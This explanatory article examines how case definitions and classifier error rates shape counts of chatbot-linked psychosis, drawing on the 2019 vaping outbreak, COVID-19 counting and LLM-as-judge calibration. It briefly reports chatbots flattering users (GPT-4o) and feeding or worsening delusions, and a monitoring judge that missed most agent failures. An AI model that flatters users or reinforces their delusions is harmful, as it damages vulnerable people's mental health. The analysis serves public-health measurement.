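# Case definitions for new chatbot-linked harms, and how they determine the count

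## What is a case definition?

A case definition is a written set of criteria for deciding whether a person or event counts as a case of some illness or harm. Epidemiologists, the scientists who study disease in populations, write one early in an outbreak investigation because they need to agree on what a case is before they can count cases. Doctors and families have described users who became delusional or suicidal while talking to a chatbot. Hospitals, AI companies and others have published figures on these harms, each using its own criteria.

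Two of the figures show how much the rule matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and grandiose ideas). With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people, the number given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. A year later, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for psychosis linked to chatbot use. They found 28 cases among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there over more than three years, or 0.013%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*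 (2026).

Different case definitions help explain why the rate was less than a fifth as high among psychiatric patients as among ChatGPT's users at large, even though we would expect patients to have the higher rate. OpenAI counted users whose messages held possible signs of psychosis or mania, without requiring a diagnosis or evidence that the chatbot had made anything worse. The Vanderbilt team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes a much narrower definition. The team searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT", excluded patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, and had three raters read the remaining notes. Patients whose notes never mentioned AI could not be counted. The raters also found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and including them would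 have doubled the count.

### The parts of a definition

The standard teaching on case definitions comes from infectious disease. *Lesson 6*, a chapter on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says a case definition should include clinical criteria and limits on person, place and time. The clinical criteria should be simple and objective, such as a temperature above a stated threshold or three loose bowel movements a day. In one example, CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* defines a case as a student at a particular high school who develops fever and cough between 4 and 24 January 2023. This definition is complete, and two people working independently could apply it to the same list of students and get the same answer.

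Some definitions also include an exposure, meaning contact with the suspected source of harm. *Lesson 6* warns against including the exposure that investigators are testing, and calls this a common mistake. Suppose investigators suspect that something in the west wing of a building is making people ill. If they define a case as illness in someone who worked in the west wing, every case will have worked there, so the cases can't show whether the west wing is the source. They should define a case as illness in anyone who worked in the building, and then compare the wings. Similarly, if a harm is defined as chatbot-linked, all the victims will have used chatbots, so their chatbot use is not evidence that chatbots caused the harm.

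Because evidence is often incomplete, most definitions have levels of certainty: suspected (sometimes "possible"), probable and confirmed. *Lesson 6* reprints the Pan American Health Organization's definition of meningococcal disease, under which a sudden high fever with a stiff neck or certain other signs is a suspected case. The case becomes probable if the patient's spinal fluid is cloudy or, during an epidemic, if the patient has a link to a confirmed case. It is confirmed when a laboratory finds the bacterium. A case can remain probable permanently if the doctor never orders the laboratory test.

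A doctor diagnoses a patient in order to treat them, and can use any relevant information. A health department uses a surveillance definition so that a case in one state means the same as a case in another. On its list of notifiable diseases, CDC says clinicians should not use surveillance definitions to make a diagnosis or decide what a patient needs. An older CDC report explains why the definitions are so blunt: "Surveillance demands uniformity, simplicity, and brevity." A doctor and a health department can therefore disagree about the same person without either being mistaken. For example, a student who falls ill on 25 January is not counted, because that date is outside the definition, even if they are as ill as the students who are.

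### Loose first, tight later

Investigators are usually advised to start with a loose case definition. A loose definition has high sensitivity, meaning it catches most of the true cases, and it gives investigators a sense of how large the problem is and whom it affects. *Lesson 6* argues, partly on practical grounds, that an investigator who has travelled to a hospital should collect data on the doubtful cases while there, because filling in a few extra forms is easier than making a second trip.

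Later, investigators move from estimating the size of the outbreak to looking for its cause. If a third of the supposed cases have some other illness, including them makes it harder to see which habits the real cases have in common. Investigators therefore drop the suspected category, and sometimes the probable one, to gain specificity, the ability to leave out people who do not have the condition.

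For new diseases, investigators have sometimes started with a narrow definition instead. They did this with AIDS and SARS so they could be sure that the people they were describing had the disease. Once the cause was known and a test existed, health officials widened the definitions to include early and mild infections. It isn't obvious whether a definition of chatbot-linked harm should start narrow or broad. Starting narrow makes sense because the harm is new, but no laboratory test is expected that would let officials widen the definition confidently later.

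A revision can also change who counts as a case without making the definition looser or tighter overall. In 1989 an unknown illness appeared that combined muscle pain with a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Officials first defined a case as a count of at least 2,000 per cubic millimetre with no other known cause. They later lowered the threshold to 1,000 but added a requirement of muscle pain severe enough to disrupt daily life, with no infection or tumour that could account for the findings. *Lesson 6* lists seven patients for students to classify under both rules. Each rule yields four cases, so the totals don't show that the revised rule excludes a patient with a count of 2,064 and milder pain and includes one with a count of 1,670 and severe pain.

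### From cases to rates

A case definition determines the number of cases, which is the numerator of a rate. A rate also needs a denominator, the population in which those cases arose, and a period of time. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a stated time. Period prevalence is the share of a population that meets the definition at any time in a stated period, including people who were already ill when the period began.

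CDC's *Measures of Risk* illustrates the difference between prevalence and incidence with 20 people followed for a year. Ten are ill at some point in the year, so the period prevalence is 50%. Six of the ten fell ill before the year started, which leaves four new cases. CDC divides those four by the 18 people still alive at mid-year and gets an incidence of 22 per 100, less than half the prevalence.

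OpenAI's 0.07% is a period prevalence, measured over one week. Multiplying it by 52 does not give a yearly figure, because the same person may show signs in more than one week. Prevalence depends on both how often a condition starts and how long it lasts, according to the public-health teaching site HealthKnowledge. Taken at face value, a weekly count of 560,000 users could mean about 29 million people over a year if each showed signs in only one week, or about 1.1 million if each showed signs in 26 weeks.

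The unit of count, which is what the numerator adds up, matters as much. OpenAI also reported that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the share of users who did. Both figures come from the company's analysis of the same product, and the gap comes from counting messages instead of people. Other counts of chatbot-linked harm use conversations, patients, news events or deaths.

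The denominator, or population at risk, should include only people who could become cases. Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients presumably include many who never used a chatbot and so could not have met the team's definition. Including them lowers the percentage by an amount that nobody can calculate without knowing how many there were.

### The vaping outbreak of 2019

Public health agencies have dealt before with a new harm that seemed to come from a consumer product through an unknown mechanism. In July 2019, the health departments of Illinois and Wisconsin began a joint investigation after reports of lung injury in previously healthy people who vaped (Ghinai, Pray and colleagues, 2019, *E-cigarette Product Use, or Vaping, Among Persons with Associated Lung Injury*). The patients had coughs, chest pain and shortness of breath, often with fever or vomiting. Doctors first diagnosed many of them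 with infections, but antibiotics did not help. By 27 August, 25 states had reported 215 possible cases (Schier, Meiman and colleagues, 2019, *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*). The illness was later named EVALI, for "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use–associated lung injury".

CDC and the states wrote a definition before anyone knew the cause. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they used the first 53 cases from Illinois and Wisconsin. The 30 August version had four criteria, and CDC's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019), dated 18 September, kept all four.

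A patient had to have vaped, or "dabbed" (inhaled superheated cannabis concentrate), in the 90 days before symptoms began. This criterion set both an exposure and a time limit. The exposure was deliberately broad and included any device and any substance, such as nicotine, flavourings or THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis.

The patient's lungs also had to show an infiltrate, an area where something other than air has filled the tissue. An infiltrate appears as an opacity on a chest X-ray and as a hazy patch, called ground-glass, on a CT scan. Of the four criteria, this one came closest to the textbook ideal of a simple, objective measure.

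Doctors then had to rule out infection. The minimum was a negative respiratory virus panel and, if flu was circulating locally, a negative influenza test. Any other infection tests that the patient's condition called for had to be negative too. The medical record also could not contain evidence of another plausible diagnosis, such as heart disease, a rheumatic disorder or cancer.

A patient who met all four criteria was a confirmed case. A probable case met the criteria for vaping, the scan and other diagnoses, but not the one for infection. Either tests had found an infection or doctors had not run the minimum tests, but in both situations the treating team believed that infection was not the sole cause of the injury. The two levels therefore reflected how thoroughly doctors had ruled out infection, not how severe the illness was or how heavily the patient vaped. Even a confirmed case was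 less certain than a confirmed case of meningitis because, as the case report *EVALI* notes, EVALI has no specific test and doctors diagnose it by exclusion.

The total depended heavily on whether probable cases were counted along with confirmed ones. *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak* (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020) says that states had reported 2,668 hospitalised patients by 14 January 2020, of whom 1,401 were confirmed cases and 1,267 were probable. Counting only confirmed cases would have roughly halved the total.

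States also differed in which patients they counted. *Characteristics of Hospitalized and Nonhospitalized Patients in a Nationwide Outbreak* acknowledges that some looked only for hospitalised patients, while others also reported outpatients. When CDC compared states in *Demographic, Product, and Substance-Use Characteristics of Hospitalized Patients*, it used hospitalised cases per million residents. That rate is easy to calculate from census figures, but it would be higher in a state with more vapers even if vaping were equally dangerous everywhere.

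### How the definition helped to find the cause

CDC included vaping in its definition of EVALI, which seems to be the mistake its own textbook warns against. Because every EVALI patient had vaped by definition, the case list alone could not show that vapers had more lung injury than other people. But the definition named no product or ingredient, so investigators could still ask which kind of vaping the patients had in common.

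THC use stood out early, because 75 of the 86 patients interviewed in Illinois and Wisconsin had vaped it. But most people who vape might also use THC, so Illinois ran an online survey of vapers for comparison. *Risk Factors for E-Cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)* (Navon, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21% of the 4,631 respondents had used THC products in the past three months, compared with at least 85% of EVALI patients. Volunteers in an online survey are a rough control group, but who chose to respond is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

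Chemists narrowed the search further. New York's state laboratory found high concentrations of vitamin E acetate, an oily additive, in patients' vaping devices, and the state issued a public warning on 5 September (*Investigation of Vaping Fluids Recovered From New York State*). Blount, Karwowski and colleagues then tested fluid washed from the lungs of 29 patients in ten states (*Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak*, 2019). All 29 samples contained vitamin E acetate, and none contained detectable amounts of the other suspected additives, such as plant oils. They also found THC or its breakdown products in three patients who had said they did not use THC.

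Blount and colleagues had no healthy comparison group and said they needed one. A later comparison, summarised in the review *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health*, found the additive in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 people without the illness.

The broad definition included some patients whose accounts do not fit the vitamin E explanation. Among the 2,022 hospitalised patients whose products investigators knew, 14% reported vaping only nicotine. Krishnasamy and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may have misreported what they used, that others may have been injured by something else, or that the highly sensitive definition may have included people who never had EVALI. The question is still open. *Prospective follow-up of New York City residents* traced patients in 2020 and 2021 but could not determine what had injured the nicotine-only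 group.

### Where chatbots differ

The 2019 investigators had lung scans, which two radiologists in different states could both examine, even if they disagreed about what they saw. No scan or laboratory test shows a delusion, so a clinician has to infer one from what a patient says and how firmly the patient believes it. A definition is still possible, and CDC notes that some of the syndromes it already tracks have no confirmatory laboratory test. But "confirmed" then rests on trained judgement, and the count depends on how consistently people apply it. Psychiatric News points out that the Vanderbilt team's rating system has not been clinically validated.

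The rule about other diagnoses also works poorly for chatbot harms. EVALI excluded patients whose lung injury had another plausible explanation. In 64% of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. A strict version of the EVALI rule would exclude most of those patients, even though they may be the very people chatbots harm. Without any such rule, the count would include many people who have an ordinary psychotic illness and happen to use ChatGPT.

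Exposure is a weaker filter too. Hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot every week, so requiring "any chatbot use in the past 90 days" would exclude far fewer people than the vaping rule did. Investigators can learn more by leaving the details of exposure open, as CDC did. The Vanderbilt definition didn't specify a model, so the team could see that 24 of its 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. More people were using chatbots by then as well, so the timing is only a reason to investigate further.

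Chatbot use should be easier to verify than vaping. Tests of lung fluid contradicted three patients' accounts of what they had inhaled, and a saved conversation could similarly be used to check a patient's memory of a chatbot exchange, word for word. The Vanderbilt raters worked from medical notes, which documented no chatbot use for 28 patients with delusions about AI. Chat histories might have shown whether those patients had used a chatbot at all.

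## How do errors in a definition change the count?

A case definition can miss someone who has the condition or include someone who doesn't. A clinician who interviewed everyone would make fewer of both errors, but nobody can interview hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Large-scale counts therefore use simpler rules, and when the condition is rare, most of the people counted may not have it.

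### The two-by-two table

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, has the condition we want to count. Suppose also that a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90 of the 100, and a specificity of 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
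| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 1,090 people, about eleven times the true number. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues), CDC's manual for checking disease counts, uses the same table to define two measures. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that are flagged, comes from the first column and is 90 of 100, or 90%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, comes from the first row and is 90 of 1,090, or 8%.

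The general formula follows from the table. Call the true prevalence p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. True cases make up a share p of the population, and the detector flags Se of them. Everyone else makes up 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two groups gives the apparent prevalence, the share of the population that the detector flags:

Apparent prevalence = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

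Positive predictive value = (Se × p) ÷ apparent prevalence

In the example, the apparent prevalence is 0.00009 + 0.0009999, or about 0.109%, when the true figure is 0.01%.

A detector with a predictive value of 8% can still be useful. If a company wants to show people a helpline number, reaching 90 people in trouble may justify sending 1,000 unnecessary messages. But it would be a mistake to report all 1,090 as people harmed.

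### Why specificity matters most for rare harms

If we halve the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the number of people flagged falls only from 1,090 to 1,045. If we double the rate of false alarms from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number rises to 2,090. There are 9,999 people without the condition for every person who has it, so a tiny error rate among them affects the count more than a large one among the true cases.

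A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 1,000 people in a million even if nobody had the condition. A rate of 0.07% could by itself produce a figure as large as OpenAI's for psychosis or mania.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, calculates how accurate a detector must be for half of its flags to be right. If 1% of people are true cases, the detector must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as anyone else. If 1 in 10,000 are, the required ratio is 9,999. The detector in the example has a ratio of 900, which would be excellent for a common condition.

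Pinterest met this problem when estimating how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. The company therefore tunes its detector mainly to avoid false alarms. Its reviewers also found that the false alarms were usually borderline content and rarely harmless. If the same is true of chatbots, many wrongly flagged users may be distressed or hold odd beliefs without being psychotic. They might still need help, but they should not be counted as cases of psychosis.

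Raw counts can also be too low when a condition is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the prevalence at which false positives and false negatives cancel out: (1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]. For our detector that is about 1%. The raw count is too high when prevalence is below that level and too low when it is above.

An error rate measured on messages can't be applied directly to a count of users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and a company counts any user with at least one flagged message. Someone who sends 50 messages in a week then has about a 0.5% chance of being counted by mistake that week, five times the false-alarm rate in the example. This assumes the mistakes are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain users' conversations, such as those of a novelist writing about a delusional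 character, which would lower the number of people wrongly counted.

### Correcting the count

If we know the error rates, we can work backwards from the apparent prevalence to the true one. Rogan and Gladen set out the method in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence. Gathering the terms that contain p, the first formula becomes:

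Apparent prevalence = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (apparent prevalence + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms we would expect if nobody had the condition. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the cases the detector missed and for the fact that true cases can't be false alarms. In the example, 0.0010899 − 0.001 leaves 0.0000899, and dividing that by 0.899 gives 0.0001, the 1 in 10,000 we started with.

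The corrected count is exact only if the assumed error rates are exact. If we believed the specificity was 99.85% instead of 99.9%, we would expect 1,500 false alarms per million from a detector that flagged only 1,090 people, and the formula would return an impossible −456 cases per million, approximately. Raising the assumed specificity by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.95%, would give about 656 cases per million, more than six times the true count. Ausvet warns in *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, its online calculator for veterinary surveys, that a result below zero means the assumed error rates are inconsistent with the data.

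Measuring specificity that precisely takes many test cases. If we tested the detector on 10,000 people known not to have the condition and it flagged ten, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The corrected count could then be anything from below zero to almost 700 per million. Many calibration sets (the examples that people label by hand to measure a detector's errors) are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, estimated specificity from 94 examples, three of which the classifier got wrong. That may be adequate for a common feature, but a detector with 99.9% specificity would usually make no mistakes on 94 examples, so we could not tell it from a perfect one.

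### When a careful check follows a cheap screen

Investigators can reduce false alarms by checking the flagged cases again. In polio surveillance, for example, health workers report any case of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness, and investigators then find out whether polio caused it. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues note in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that the syndrome is uncommon and serious, which is why it works as a marker. The Vanderbilt team also worked in two stages, a keyword search followed by a review of the notes.

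A person must now pass both stages to be counted. The combined sensitivity is the product of the two stages' sensitivities, and the combined false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates. Suppose reviewers read the records of our 1,090 flagged users, recognise 90% of the true cases and reject 95% of the false alarms. They keep 81 true cases and 50 false ones, so the count falls to 131, much closer to 100, and the predictive value rises from 8% to 62%.

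The reviewers' 95% has to hold for the people the screen wrongly flagged, who are likely to be the hardest to judge. A conversation that was wrongly flagged because it reads like a delusion may mislead a reviewer for the same reason. If reviewers reject only half of the false alarms, 581 people remain, of whom 14% are true cases.

A second stage also cannot recover anyone the first stage missed. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that researchers usually confirm only the people who test positive. This tells them how many of the flagged people are true cases, but not how many true cases went unflagged. Checking a random sample of the unflagged people would help only if the sample were very large. In our example, only about 1 in 100,000 of them is a missed case, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

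Pinterest's approach is more practical. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, but every item has some chance of selection. The analysts then weight each item by the inverse of its chance, so an item ten times more likely to be drawn counts for a tenth as much. The score affects which items reviewers see, but reviewers still judge whether each one is a violation. Dobi and colleagues report that this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample for the same amount of labelling. A chatbot company could sample conversations in the same way, but it would still need accurate labels, because weighting doesn't correct mistakes in reading the conversations.

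### Comparing groups and periods

A flawed count can still show a trend if its error rates stay the same. The false alarms then largely cancel when we subtract one period's rate from another's. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the apparent difference equals the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. For our detector that factor is 0.899, so we would see about 90% of the real change.

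The count can understate proportional changes, however. Suppose a company changes its chatbot and halves the number of true cases from 100 to 50. The number of people flagged falls from 1,090 to 1,045, a drop of only 4%, so the company might conclude that the change did little. The count would also fall to 1,045 if the change had helped nobody and the detector had become half as sensitive.

When error rates differ between two counts, comparing them can show a change that never happened. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, perhaps because a film about chatbots led many users to joke about sentient machines, the count would rise by 46% with no increase in real cases. German and colleagues accept low sensitivity in a system that tracks trends, as long as the sensitivity stays reasonably constant. They say it changes with greater awareness, new tests and new surveillance methods,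 and they call an apparent outbreak produced by false reports a "pseudo-outbreak".

Changes to a case definition can greatly alter the count, as they did in China's first wave of COVID-19. Between 15 January and 3 March 2020, the country's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its case definition. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimated how each change affected the count.

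The first version was very narrow. A patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets and four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, including the failure of antibiotics. A laboratory then had to sequence the virus's whole genome. The second version dropped the antibiotic criterion and accepted a PCR test, which is much quicker than sequencing. The third changed only how doctors graded severity. The fourth accepted links to other affected areas and required two of the three types of clinical evidence instead of all three. The fifth, in Hubei province only, let doctors diagnose a case from symptoms and a chest scan without a virus test.

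Tsang and colleagues estimate that the share of infections counted as cases rose 7.1 times from the first version to the second, 2.8 times from the second to the fourth, and 4.2 times from the fourth to the fifth. Multiplied together, these increases make the share counted under the fifth version roughly 80 times the share under the first. China had reported 55,508 confirmed cases by 20 February. They estimate that the total would have been about 232,000 (plausible range 161,000 to 359,000) if the fifth version had applied from the start and enough tests had been available. The relative gap was widest at the beginning. Wuhan had 114 confirmed cases with symptoms by 1 January, compared with an estimated 11,000 under the fifth version.

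The changes also made the epidemic seem to grow faster than it did, because each wider definition added cases that the previous one would have missed. Before the Wuhan lockdown, cases appeared to double every 3.6 to 4.5 days, depending on the region. After adjusting for the definitions, Tsang and colleagues put the doubling time at 7.0 to 8.7 days.

These estimates come from a simple exponential growth model that assumed each revision had the same effect in every region. Laboratories were also expanding their capacity at the time, and the model can't fully separate the effect of more testing from that of looser rules. But the adjusted and unadjusted doubling times differ so much that I would not expect a better model to remove the problem.

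COVID-19 counts were also hard to compare between countries because case definitions differed. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92% of the countries with the most reported cases departed from the World Health Organization's definitions. About a third accepted non-laboratory evidence for a "confirmed" case, although WHO required a laboratory result.

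Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. Once clinicians have heard of "AI psychosis", more of them will ask patients about chatbot use and write down the answer. Recorded cases would then rise even if the number of patients harmed did not.

### When a language model does the classifying

Language models now do much of this sorting because they can process far more text than people can. Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. In 2025 and 2026, several groups studied how to correct the rates calculated from judges' labels.

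Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction. People label a calibration set, and the researchers compare the judge's answers with those labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The final margin of error covers uncertainty in both the calibration set and the main sample. In one example, about 200 labelled items narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points. That may be enough for grading a model's answers to test questions, but it is a thousand times a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

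Such corrections can change the results a good deal. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had a model look for signs of four types of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. Adjusting for the judgements of human reviewers lowered all four estimates, though the margins of error stayed wide, especially for the rarer types. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for faulty references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are faulty, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. The newer models that have replaced GPT-5.1 may well make fewer mistakes, but a low base rate would reduce their predictive value too.

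A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about 20% of the known types of failure. On one set of conversations, it reported no failures at all. The correction can't help there because there are no reported failures to scale up, and only human review could show whether the true rate was near zero.

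Researchers disagree about how widely one calibration can be applied. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the calibration set has a different mix of cases from the main sample, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an item is truly a case. This helps with rare harms, because researchers can include as many true cases in the calibration set as they can find. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that the judge's mistakes often don't meet this condition when people compare two models.

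Fiedler had judges grade biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could rank them in the wrong order, with a margin of error narrow enough to make that order look certain. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, so a mistake in the error rates distorts the result most when the judge is poor.

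I think Fiedler's worry applies to chatbot harms. A company might run the same judge on conversations from its old and new models to see whether the new one produced fewer delusional conversations. If the new model wrote in a different style, the judge's errors could change as well. The company would need people to label conversations from both models, and to do so again whenever it updated the judge. Dobi and colleagues keep the judge's version fixed where they can. When the rate jumps, they relabel the same items and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting that the change is real.

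Accuracy can vary as much between categories as between models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted reports of security problems into types and found that the classifier's predictive value ranged from 93% for one type to 13% for another. At those rates, a type with 100 reports might contain 13 real ones and a type with 20 reports might contain 19, so ranking the types by raw count would put them in the wrong order.

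### Agreement between raters

Every correction so far needs a reference standard, a better method for determining who has the condition. For delusions, the best available standard is usually a trained person's judgement, so researchers check whether two raters who read the same material agree.

Percentage agreement, the simplest measure, can be high for a rare feature even when raters mostly disagree about which cases have it. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags ten as delusional, with only two in common. They agree on those two and on the 982 that neither flagged, which gives 98.4% agreement, but they agree on only two of the 18 that either flagged.

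Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement we would expect by chance. *Beyond kappa* gives the standard method, which works out how often the raters would match if each kept the same overall rate of flagging but their choices were unrelated:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Each of our raters flags 1% of conversations, so by chance both would flag 0.01% and neither would flag 98.01%. Expected agreement is therefore 98.02%. The raters agreed on 98.4%, so kappa is (0.984 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or about 0.19. If each rater had flagged half and they had still agreed on 98.4%, kappa would have been 0.97.

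Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement on rare features. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reviews the argument that two skilled raters may both say "no" most of the time because "no" is usually right, yet kappa treats much of that agreement as luck. Kappa is also zero if one rater finds a single case and the other finds none. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorders, found pairs of clinicians with a kappa of 0 for a rare diagnosis but an AC1 of about 0.89. AC1 is an alternative measure that stays close to the percentage agreement.

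For a count of rare cases, though, agreement about the obvious non-cases matters little. I would want to see the full table of the raters' decisions, including how many cases both flagged. In our example, a team would report two cases if it counted only the conversations both raters flagged, and 18 if it counted those either rater flagged. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two raters with the same training can make the same mistakes.

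### Where to draw the line

Totals can also vary widely with how strict a rule is, even when raters apply it perfectly. "Social media addiction" is a useful precedent because, like most of the harms people attribute to chatbots, it has no laboratory test. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021) pooled 63 samples with 34,798 respondents. The average prevalence was 5% in studies with the strictest type of classification, 13% in those with an intermediate type, and 25% in those with the loosest.

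The studies surveyed different people, so strictness may not explain the whole gap. Prevalence was also about twice as high in countries that the analysis classed as collectivist as in individualist ones. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* (Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk, 2022) removed this problem by applying four rules to the same people. In that study, 573 British and 474 American adults answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Each question covered one supposed symptom, such as withdrawal or conflict with work.

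| Rule | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| All six symptoms, each scored 4 or more | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| At least four symptoms scored 4 or more | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| All six symptoms, each scored 3 or more | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| At least four symptoms scored 3 or more | 15.0% | 11.0% |

In the British sample, four people count as addicted to social media under the strictest rule and 86 under the loosest. The respondents and their answers are the same, so the whole difference comes from the rule. Someone who scores 3 on four of the questions and 1 on the other two is classed as addicted only under the loosest rule. Researchers would have to decide what they mean by addiction before they could call that person a false alarm or a missed case.

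## What do people mean by "AI psychosis"?

"AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and journalists made the name popular while researchers were still collecting their first cases. Researchers disagree about which symptoms it includes and what part the chatbot must have played. Their definitions differ far more than those in the British and American survey of social media addiction, where everyone answered the same six questions and only the cut-off changed.

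### From a question to a popular label

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought they might, because conversations with a chatbot seem realistic and because few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations of it (summarised in Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, *Characterizing the spiral*, 2026). A later article, *Chatbots and delusions*, describes the concern at that point as "merely based on speculation".

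Cases began to appear in the press in 2025. In May, *Rolling Stone* wrote about people losing relatives to spiritual fantasies that chatbots had fed, and in June *The New York Times* described users whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling". Users, relatives and journalists had also been emailing Østergaard accounts of delusions linked to chatbots, and that summer, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), he wrote that he now thought his hypothesis was probably right. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) called the hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient". *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, from Østergaard's own Aarhus University, was more guarded, noting that anecdotes were multiplying but evidence was still lacking.

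Researchers were working from the same press stories. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) describes an early review that gathered 17 possible cases from the media, none clinically validated. The paper also reports that researchers and journalists used "chatbot psychosis", "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" interchangeably.

People have since come to use the label more loosely. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, complains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) warns that the public may already be applying it to mania without psychosis and to emotional dependence, and that it is turning into slang for software errors or ordinary heavy use. These are clinicians' impressions, and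 nobody seems to have sampled posts or news stories to check how many of them describe psychosis.

Academic papers can also use terms loosely. A 2026 review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, numbers its sources as cases, but "Case 21" is a letter from experts and "Case 22" is a review of other research. Counting the numbered cases would therefore give the wrong number of patients.

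### Psychosis, delusion and mania

People with psychosis lose contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. Someone who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) warns against confusing such hallucinations with an "AI hallucination", which is a false statement from a chatbot. Some people with psychosis also speak so disjointedly that others can't follow them, or lose motivation and interest in being around other people.

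The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Someone who is wrong, or enthusiastic about a strange theory, is therefore not necessarily delusional. Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for a strongly held belief that falls short of a delusion.

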